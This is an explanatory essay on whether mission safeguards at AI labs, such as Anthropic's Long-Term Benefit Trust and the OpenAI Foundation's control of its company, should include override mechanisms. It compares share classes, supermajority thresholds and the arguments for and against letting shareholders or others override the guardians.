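# Whether mission safeguards at AI labs should include escape valves

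## What a mission safeguard is and what counts as an escape valve

Shareholders ordinarily control a company by electing its directors, who choose the chief executive. If shareholders dislike the results, they can elect other directors. A few companies have added a mission safeguard, which is a legal arrangement meant to hold the company to a stated public purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit. The people who operate the safeguard are its guardians, and they may be trustees, foundation directors or independent directors.

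Two leading AI developers have a mission safeguard. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a group of trustees elects most of the board. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the people in these positions as "self-appointed mission guardians" who decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its former owner Unilever.

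An override, or escape valve, is a way for other people to change, suspend or end a safeguard, or remove its guardians, without the guardians' consent.

### Why an AI company would bind itself

The usual argument for mission safeguards starts from externalities, the costs and benefits a transaction imposes on people outside it. Anthropic set out this reasoning when it announced its trust. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over what a company does to them, but the general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot. The larger the externalities, the less reason to expect ordinary corporate governance to serve the public. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as great benefits to health and safety. Laws and social norms already restrain polluters and banks, but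 Anthropic thought they had not caught up with AI and that it could partly fill the gap by restraining itself.

Anthropic held that profit and public benefit usually align, since safety research depends on advanced models, which depend on revenue. It expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial strategy alone and focus on extreme events. For example, they might ensure that the company's leaders test a future model for catastrophic risks even if a rival then reaches the market first. Such a safeguard may do nothing visible for years. Its first serious use is likely to come when a lot of money is at stake and race pressure (the push to loosen a safeguard because rivals without one may move first) is strongest. The current managers' good intentions offer little protection then, because shareholders can replace those managers.

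### Why the public benefit form binds weakly

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit the company has named. The provisions that follow weaken this duty considerably. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit. The law treats a balancing decision as proper if it is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The company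 must report on its mission every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its own rules require more.

The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) summarizes the case. A private PBC needed capital, and a committee of its board agreed to a financing that would raise two existing investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance the three interests, and it dismissed the claims. Directors can therefore put the mission ahead of the price with some confidence, but the ruling doesn't help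 outsiders make them do so. The same protection presumably covers an informed and disinterested board that strikes the balance in favor of investors, since the deal the court let stand gave two investors control.

Only shareholders can still elect, remove and sue a PBC's directors, as Anthropic pointed out when explaining why it did not think PBC status was enough. That status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone who represents it. It is also fairly easy to give up. Until 2020, a company needed a supermajority vote (more than a simple majority) to convert into or out of the form. Delaware then dropped the requirement, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026).

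### The legal parts of a stronger safeguard

To bind itself more tightly, a company has to move some of the power over directors away from ordinary shareholders. It starts with the charter, or certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets its purpose, share classes and voting rights. Anthropic's charter, for instance, commits it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

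A charter can create a special class of shares with rights that ordinary shares lack. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, explains that its Class T stock has no claim on profits but lets its holder elect and remove a majority of the directors. The holder fills four of the seven seats and a general shareholder vote fills the other three, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

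A purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), holds the special shares at Anthropic. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but a purpose trust exists to achieve an aim, and the LTBT's aim is the same as the company's. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, nobody has an obvious right to complain if the trustees neglect their task. Delaware therefore allows the trust's terms to appoint an "enforcer", and under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, a court appoints one if nobody else is available. A person with only a general public interest in the trust's purpose can't ask the court for an enforcer unless the trust's terms allow it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the LTBT, reports that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have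 held enough shares for long enough. This is slightly odd, because the trustees are there to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public's.

OpenAI uses a controlling foundation, a nonprofit with power over a for-profit company. Fried and Reiter note in their summary of *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and that the foundation's safety committee can block the company's actions on safety and security. All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

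The guardians in these two cases are Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, and the directors of OpenAI's foundation. Supermajority requirements make the arrangement harder to change. In the LTBT's original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and the required share of votes rose as the trustees gained power.

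### Five kinds of override

People use the word "override" for at least five different acts, which leave different things standing afterwards.

Amending the safeguard's terms changes what the guardians may do but leaves them in office. An example would be a vote that cut the trustees' board seats from four to two. Anthropic described its supermajority provisions, which allow changes to "the Trust and its powers", as a "failsafe".

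Removing guardians transfers their powers to other people without changing those powers. This may go further than amendment, though it looks milder, because new guardians can agree to whatever the old ones refused, and every later change will then have the guardians' consent.

Reversing a single decision leaves the safeguard body's powers and members unchanged. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's license. Unilever overrode them in 2022 and gave the licensee permanent rights (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

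Some escape valves end the safeguard altogether. Gioino, writing before Anthropic published its filing, used the phrase "kill switch" for the power of a supermajority of Anthropic's investors to terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. From the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A safeguard lapses when it ends on a date or condition fixed in advance. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and that share will disappear once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It is debatable whether founder control is a mission safeguard, but the mechanism is the same. A lapse is an override only when someone other than the guardians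 can trigger the condition or refuse a renewal. If the guardians themselves let the date pass, they have consented to the lapse.

These are easy to confuse, and the Ben & Jerry's case shows why the difference matters. Fried told Gioino that the directors there "couldn't easily be removed", but Unilever found a way to reverse their decision without removing anyone. A claim that investors can or cannot override a company's guardians therefore means little until one knows which act it refers to. One also has to know which document to check. In October 2026, before Anthropic's stock market listing, a pseudonymous analyst searched the company's charter and found no provision by which other shareholders could override the trust (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The analyst concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not then public.

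### Changes with consent, and changes under pressure

A change to a safeguard is not an override if the guardians agree to it. The LTBT's designers provided three routes for amendment. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a board majority, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also act alone, which is the only override of the three. Anthropic expected most adjustments to be made by agreement.

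The size of a change does not determine whether it counts as an escape valve. The most drastic change available under the charter that loops examined was converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares, which would have ended the trustees' hold on the board. That conversion required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares.

Guardians' consent can also be a formality. An informal override is pressure, such as mass resignation or withheld funding, that defeats guardians without using any legal power over them. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way, as Gioino relates. Formally, the directors changed their own minds, so a record of guardians agreeing to something is weak evidence that they wanted it. A more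 useful test is what would have happened if they had refused. Legal drafting cannot prevent this kind of pressure, because employees remain free to resign and investors remain free to withhold their money.

### How much the law leaves open

Corporate and trust law usually leave some route to change, even if the founders wanted none. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* allows a company to amend almost any part of its charter, including its purposes, if the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares approve it. A charter is not a "forever" contract, in the words of Open Casebook's *Introduction to the Law of Corporations*. Drafters can still make amendment hard. Shareholders cannot start the process without the board, so guardians who elect most of the directors may be able to stop an amendment before any vote.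 A class of shares gets a separate vote if the amendment would harm its special rights, and only the same supermajority can repeal a supermajority rule. Trust law is stricter about purposes. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), people can alter a trust's purpose only through a separate modification procedure or through the section's own rule, which covers cases such as a purpose that has become unlawful. Since 2025, the modification procedure has required every serving enforcer of a purpose trust to consent in writing, or to state in writing that they do not object, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. A company designing a safeguard is therefore mostly choosing which route to leave open and how hard to make it.

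### The question in dispute

Should anyone be able to override the guardians of an AI company's mission, and if so who, by what vote and after what delay? Fried thinks guardians stay within reasonable bounds when they can be dismissed. Anthropic, which built in that possibility, also worried about "end runs while the stakes are high". Both concerns are reasonable, and which should weigh more depends largely on facts that are hard to obtain.

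The case for an escape valve depends partly on how often guardians fail and how often people misuse overrides. Guardians may misjudge a situation or damage the mission while acting on its behalf. They may also fall into capture, which means that guardians, or those who can override them, serve a private interest instead of the mission. People might misuse an override by, for instance, dismissing guardians who were right to delay a profitable product. Gioino counts only three companies that have ever had guardians able to overrule investors, far too few to estimate either rate. Even knowing the rates would not settle the matter, because some errors do more harm than others. If misuse of an override let a company release a dangerous system that nobody could recall, even rare misuse might do more harm than many ordinary misjudgments by guardians. But captured guardians could approve the same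 release, and without an override nobody inside the company would have the legal power to stop them.

A shareholder vote that removes captured trustees works exactly like one that removes honest trustees who have just cost the shareholders money. It is an open question whether rules can allow the first and block the second. They would need a requirement that affects the two votes differently, such as whose agreement is needed, how long the voters must wait, or what they must disclose first.

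## The override routes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust against the trustees' wishes. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, its founders took a majority of the general vote and its employees gained a say over one of the directors the trust chooses. OpenAI's investors have no comparable power over the foundation that controls the company.

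### Anthropic's 2023 design

Anthropic planned for something like the trust as early as its Series A funding round in 2021, whose documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the legal structure and considered who should serve. At the close of its Series C round, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock, which only the trust could hold. It also gave investors in the Series C and later rounds a board seat of their own.

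The trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic wanted to be able to correct an experimental structure, and it thought young companies work best when they have few people to consult.

The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Each served a one-year term, so that colleagues would reconsider every year whether to keep them. Morley and colleagues add that the trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing successors. The trustees could also ask the company for information, but it could withhold information for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential data.

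The same amendment procedures applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. If the procedures had differed, people who wanted to weaken the trust could have targeted the document that was easiest to change. One procedure, agreement between the trustees and the directors, expired once the trustees could elect a majority of the board. This makes sense, because the trustees would otherwise have been seeking agreement from people they had chosen.

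Anthropic made the supermajority that shareholders need for an override rise over time because it expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience and expected the stakes to grow. The override would therefore be easiest to use while the trust was new and weak, and hardest once the company's technology had become powerful.

### The 75% and 85% thresholds

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave a figure for the supermajority when they described the design. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and quoted the relevant clauses in its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. To change the charter's terms on the trust, shareholders had to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold". They could do this by winning either a large share of all votes excluding the trust's, or separate votes among the founders, the Series A investors and the other investors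 with voting preferred stock. Both routes became harder in November 2025.

| Way of reaching the threshold | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of all voting shares | 75% | 85% |
| Separate votes, all of which must pass | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

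The trust would gain the right to elect a board majority on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. It gained that right through the fundraising condition in November 2024, and the thresholds rose a year later.

These figures apply to charter changes, which the shareholders could not make alone. At least 75% of the directors also had to agree, which meant four on a board of five. Once the trust had chosen three of the five, a change would have needed support from at least two of the trust's choices. The trustees themselves did not have to consent, but the directors they chose could block the change.

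This does not match the "failsafe" that Anthropic had described, which was supposed to work without the trustees. AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy and suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the unpublished trust agreement. The blog also found a clause that seemed to stop the company from disempowering the trust while the Class T stock existed, which would be until the trust chose to convert it. The blogger thought this reading "seems crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding, but loops found something close to this in a later version of the charter.

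The thresholds also show that founders had a part in the override well before the company went public, because any attempt through separate votes needed their support. If they held enough shares, they could also have blocked a single vote of all shares, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they did. AI Lab Watch concluded that public information was not enough to work out who held the voting shares, partly because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not. The distribution matters because one shareholder with 16% of the votes could block an override that required 85%, but if nobody had more than 5%, several shareholders would have to withhold their support.

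AI Lab Watch also worried that the company and long-standing shareholders might override the trustees through their right to enforce the trust. The blogger later reported being told that this right is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules. If so, the company and shareholders can't use it to override trustees who are acting within their powers.

### The charter just before the public offering

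By October 2026, common shareholders elected two of the board's seven directors, investors with voting preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four. loops found no shareholder override in the charter and presumed that the trust agreement held one, which fits AI Lab Watch's earlier suspicion. If either is right, the override that Anthropic advertised in 2023 was in a document the public could not see.

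The charter gave the trust itself narrower powers than some descriptions suggest. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. According to loops, the charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trust could then presumably try to stop them through the directors it had chosen. In the 2024 version, the notice period for a transfer of half the voting power was five calendar days.

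That route works only if the trust fills its seats. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. Directors chosen by the trust then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but did not have one, even though nobody had overridden it. The trust had also been slow to elect its first director, which it was due to do in September 2023. The company announced Kreps's election in May 2024.

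### The share classes after the offering

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve special voting shares for the founders. Anthropic published its plans in its registration statement of October 26, 2026, which it was still revising on November 17 (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Trading began on November 19. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

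The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
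| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust's four seats should not be added to the founders' 50.1%, because they are powers over different things. Between them, the trust and the founders can elect the whole board, and ordinary investors normally cannot elect anyone.

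**Class T.** The trust has a single share with no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The company merged the trust's previous 1,000 shares into one in September 2026, which did not affect the trust's powers. The trustees still choose their own successors, now by majority vote and with advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Zinner found in the final prospectus that they can renew their one-year terms without limit. One of the five positions was vacant. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only original trustee remaining. The other trustees were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

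The Class T share has no expiry date, but the registration statement provides for a future without it, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" (quoted in KSL). If somebody with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Those provisions offer little protection because they leave directors so much discretion.

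The founders' Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. Wise (2026) worked out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it. If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a serious split among the founders would leave the decision to ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Super-voting stock of this kind is common among technology companies, but the trust is much more unusual. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

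**Class N.** Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The number of voting investors may therefore grow, but under present rules the founders would still outvote them.

### The employees' vote on one director

Employees have a new way to overrule the trust, but only on one seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and then put the matter to an employee vote. Zinner's reading of the final prospectus confirms that one of the trust's seats requires extra approval.

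The founders' votes elect three of the board's seven directors. If the designated director sides with those three, the four have a majority, and the trust can't remove that director without cause if the committee and the employees object. The trust would still control its other three seats but could no longer be sure of controlling the board.

As reported, though, the committee and the employees can only keep a director whom the trust wants to remove or reject a nominee. They can't seat their own candidate, so the trust must have chosen any director they protect. If they reject a nominee and the seat stays empty, the board could split three to three. Under the charter that loops read in October, the chief executive would usually have broken such a tie.

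The committee is not independent of the founders either, since Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its seven founders, sits on it. Stock exchange rules would normally call for a committee of independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust.

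This is probably what Mowshowitz meant when he concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can do so on the designated seat and, in some circumstances, on the balance of the board, but this does not give them the power to abolish the trust.

### Whether the override moved from investors

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter described Anthropic's override as belonging to investors. Five months later, Mowshowitz described one that belonged to founders and employees. The difference is only partly due to Anthropic moving the power from one group to the other.

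Shareholders seem to have kept the power to end the trust. 凤凰网 reports that the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves. The same figure took effect in the charter in November 2025, which suggests that the old shareholder route survived in some form. The founders and employees gained a different kind of override, which reverses a decision about one director and leaves the trust in place.

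Investors would still find the 85% vote very hard to win. If the count includes the founders' Class F share, everyone else together has only 49.9%. If it includes only Class A stock, the founders still have about 240 million shares each. Together, those shares make up about a seventh of the class, by a rough calculation from the published holdings, which is close to the 15% needed to block the vote. Amazon and Google could not vote in either case unless the terms give Class N shares a special vote.

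So the investors' override probably still exists, but they can hardly use it without the founders. The founders had influence over it before the offering, since the 2024 charter already gave them a separate vote on one of the two routes, but the employees' role is new.

Investors apparently agreed to much of this, since the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special shares. Some may have thought that founders with the controlling vote would protect the business from overzealous trustees. That would be reasonable as long as the founders also want the company to prosper, but investors would have little recourse if founders and trustees agreed on a costly decision.

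An investor that loses votes keeps its other means of pressure. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply its chips or computing capacity, and their contracts set the conditions on which it can draw further financing. After the offering, Google still had $10 billion available to lend or invest on such conditions, and AMD had up to $2.5 billion that depended on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. The company is also less exposed than it was, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, against contractual commitments of $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. But its longer-term commitments are roughly $900 billion, so it may need outside money again.

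### Which terms remain undisclosed

At the start of October 2026, three important documents were unpublished. The trust agreement governs the trustees and probably contains the shareholder override. The voting agreement appears to bind the trust as well as other shareholders, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. An investors' rights agreement probably gave extra powers to the director elected by preferred shareholders. On October 22, Bilanz still described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed.

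The registration statement appeared four days later and clarified several points, including the Class T share's lack of an expiry date, how trustees are appointed and the employees' role. The published summaries of the 85% vote do not specify which classes of share count towards it or whether the directors must also agree. It is also unclear whether shareholders could hold the vote before the founders' control ends, because the TechCrunch account mentions it while describing what happens afterwards.

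Without knowing these terms, nobody can tell whether the shareholder vote would work as an escape valve in practice. If the vote becomes available only after the founders have left, investors have no way to end the trust for years, perhaps decades. If the directors must agree, the directors chosen by the trust could protect it, as they could under the 2024 charter.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the arrangement is a gamble on the trustees' character. *As Anthropic Goes Public* describes any change to the structure as needing substantial agreement from several parties, which seems a fair summary of the known terms. This would make it difficult to dislodge a captured trust, but also an honest one that had annoyed the investors.

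### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, when it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company, which would not ordinarily be enough to elect a board. Its control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms this right.

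Investors cannot vote to dismiss the foundation or its directors, because their shares are in the company and the foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders. Even if every outside investor agreed that the foundation had made a terrible mistake, they could not replace it, whereas Anthropic's shareholders might, at least in principle, be able to end the trust.

At OpenAI, changes to the arrangement need the consent of the foundation's board, with the attorneys general of California and Delaware as an outside check. Private parties therefore cannot override the foundation, though employees and investors can still apply informal pressure, like the pressure that brought Altman back in 2023.

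The foundation can also intervene in decisions more directly than Anthropic's trust can. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to rely on the directors they had chosen, or replace those directors and wait for the new ones to act. Frazier could not find an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

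Under OpenAI's ordinary procedure, an internal advisory group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's authority is a check on that decision, but how well it works depends on whether members are willing to use it against colleagues who may sit on the board with them.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, who attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gave the foundation more real control than earlier proposals had, but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders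 find it hard to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

The two companies' guardians also have different financial interests. Anthropic designed its trust so that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's foundation owns a quarter of the business it supervises, so it has more money for its charitable aims if the shares do well. Its directors could therefore come to favor profit even without pressure from investors, and nobody outside the foundation could vote them out for it.

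### The routes compared

The founders' Class F share appears in the table because it affects every general vote at Anthropic.

| Safeguard | Who can override it | Required vote | Outside consent | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 design | Shareholders, without the trustees | A supermajority that rises over time; Anthropic gave no figure | None | None |
| Charter terms on the trust, 2024 version | Shareholders and directors together | 75% of all votes, or 85% from November 2025; alternatively, separate votes of founders and investors. Either way, 75% of the board as well | None | None |
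| Anthropic's trust after the 2026 offering | Ordinary shareholders, who can end it | 85%; unclear which shares count | None reported | None |
| The trust's choice of its designated director | The nominating committee and the employees | The committee refuses approval, then the employees vote | None reported | None reported |
| The founders' Class F share | Nobody but the founders, who can reportedly give up control ten years after the offering | The founders' own decision | None reported | When fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days |
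| The OpenAI Foundation's control | No investor; the foundation's board can agree to changes | A decision of the foundation's board | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None reported |

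## The case for an override

Morley and colleagues gave two reasons for letting a supermajority of shareholders change Anthropic's trust without the trustees' agreement. The trust was novel, so its designers wanted to be able to correct it, and shareholders needed some protection against the trustees. Fried and Reiter later added that guardians who can lose their positions will behave more sensibly. If so, an override could help the mission as well as the investors.

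### Terms that go out of date

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what should happen in every possible situation. Nearly all long contracts are incomplete, because their writers cannot foresee everything and because some of what matters most, such as whether an AI model is dangerous, is hard to prove to a court. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used the term "residual right of control" for the power to decide whatever a contract leaves unsettled. They argued that owning something essentially means holding that right.

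Mission safeguards have the same gaps, and AI makes them unusually wide. Anthropic wrote its trust's terms in 2023, when nobody could predict AI's abilities, dangers or cost. One trigger for the trust's board majority was $6 billion of fundraising, and by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The rapid growth did no obvious harm in this case, because it only brought the trust's powers forward by about two and a half years.

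Other outdated terms could do real damage. Suppose a trust's terms required its trustees to review any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers then learned to train dangerous models with less. Trustees who followed the terms would spend their time on harmless models and never review the dangerous ones. Or suppose the terms barred the company from releasing a model above some level of ability. That might be wise while the company led the field, but once several rivals had released such models, the ban might protect nobody, and it would leave the company with less money for safety research and less influence over everyone else.

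OpenAI's early history is a real example. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It relied on donations at first, but its directors soon concluded that these could not pay for what they planned. In 2019 they moved the business into a company that could take investors' money, and the phrase about financial return disappeared from the mission statement. If the founders had made the original arrangement unalterable, OpenAI would probably have stayed small. Some people would have preferred that, but the founders wanted to influence how AI developed, which would have been difficult for a small research charity.

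Lawyers have a much older name for this problem, the "dead hand", which refers to people controlling property after their death through the terms they left behind. In *Corporation and Church Property* (1833), John Stuart Mill objected that a permanent endowment turns what somebody wanted on one day into a rule for centuries, even though that person might have changed their mind the next morning. English judges had already developed the rule against perpetuities, which stopped people from tying up property in private trusts for much longer than a lifetime plus 21 years. Delaware abolished this rule in 1995 for trusts that hold personal property, which includes shares. Anthropic's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust could still be choosing directors after everyone who agreed to its terms has died.

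The dead-hand objection is that the founders could not know what later generations would face, and that it is not obvious why they should be able to bind those generations. But neither point favors shareholders in particular. If the people who have to live with a technology should be able to revise old rules about it, the general public has at least as good a claim as a company's investors, and an override held by investors gives the public no say.

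### Guardians who can adapt

A good reply to all this is that a safeguard can last without being rigid. Anthropic's trustees have the same broad purpose as the company, and they can reconsider each year what it requires. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the founders gave the trustees part of the residual right of control, so somebody already has the job of filling gaps in the written terms. OpenAI's change of course in 2019 supports the reply, because the guardians made it themselves and nobody had to override them. Guardians can also consent to formal amendments when the written terms get in their way.

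An override therefore matters only when the guardians refuse a change. They will often refuse because they disagree about what the mission requires. Unforeseen circumstances may have started the disagreement, but resolving it means deciding whose judgment should prevail, and the age of the terms has little bearing on that decision.

The reply is weaker when the outdated part of the safeguard is the guardians' own power. Governments might one day regulate AI so well that a private trust only adds delay, or five part-time trustees might prove too few for the work. Trustees could recognize this and step aside, and the terms of Anthropic's trust reportedly let it withdraw with the board's approval. But people rarely conclude that the world no longer needs their office, so wide discretion cannot replace an override in these cases.

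The supermajority required for the override in Anthropic's trust rises over time. That makes sense if the likely mistakes are ones that show up early, such as a badly designed appointment process. It helps much less with terms that are sound today but obsolete in thirty years. If outdated terms were the main worry, one would expect the override to become easier to use over time, or at least no harder.

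### Agents without principals

Another worry is that the guardians may be flawed even if the terms are sound. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, give the fullest account of how this could happen. They identify three beliefs behind the decision to appoint guardians with power over investors: that a company should serve society as well as its investors, that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to do this, and that guardians who can overrule investors will represent society properly. They dispute the third belief.

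Economists call someone who acts for another person an agent, and the other person the principal. Agents have their own interests, so principals need some way to influence them. Shareholders ordinarily have two ways to influence directors. They can replace them, and they can approve paying them in shares, so that directors gain when shareholders do.

Neither the threat of replacement nor incentive pay works on guardians. They choose their own successors, so the people they are meant to serve cannot replace them. Incentive pay fails because benefiting humanity is an open-ended goal, with nothing like a share price to measure progress. A company could pay its trustees a bonus for every year without a serious accident, but they might then block useful models along with dangerous ones, or prefer not to hear about accidents. Fried and Reiter therefore call guardians "agents without principals".

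Most critics expect the guardians of a lab's mission to do too little. An AI company depends on investors, large business partners, talented founders and employees who own shares, all of whom have reasons to prefer profit. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which describes employees with shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission. No comparable group supports the guardians. If they give way a little each time, the safeguard may formally remain in place but achieve nothing.

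Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. People with nothing to lose from a decision may act boldly on weak grounds, or confuse the mission with a cause of their own. They may then both harm investors and set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They say this has already happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, two of the three companies that have had such guardians.

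Good initial appointments do not remove the danger. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements with Unilever out of public view for about twenty years. Fried told Gioino that the designer of a safeguard must "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as the first guardians. This reverses the dead-hand objection, because the founders' rules may stay the same while the power to interpret them passes to people the founders never knew.

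### Whether the threat of dismissal makes guardians moderate

In Fried and Reiter's terms, guardians are "fully insulated" if investors have no way to remove them and "partly insulated" if a large enough majority can. Fried and Reiter prefer partial insulation, mainly because it restrains guardians before anyone votes. Guardians who know roughly how much shareholders will tolerate can go up to that limit but have a reason not to cross it. Fried told Gioino that guardians still influence the company, but "they can't go too far".

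Fried and Reiter doubt the obvious objection that investors would use the same threat to stop guardians from doing their job. They do not expect a supermajority of shareholders to strongly oppose guardians who act when humanity is really at risk. Even if shareholders were opposed, they might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Shareholders would therefore be most likely to vote to dismiss guardians when the guardians had behaved unreasonably and few outsiders would object.

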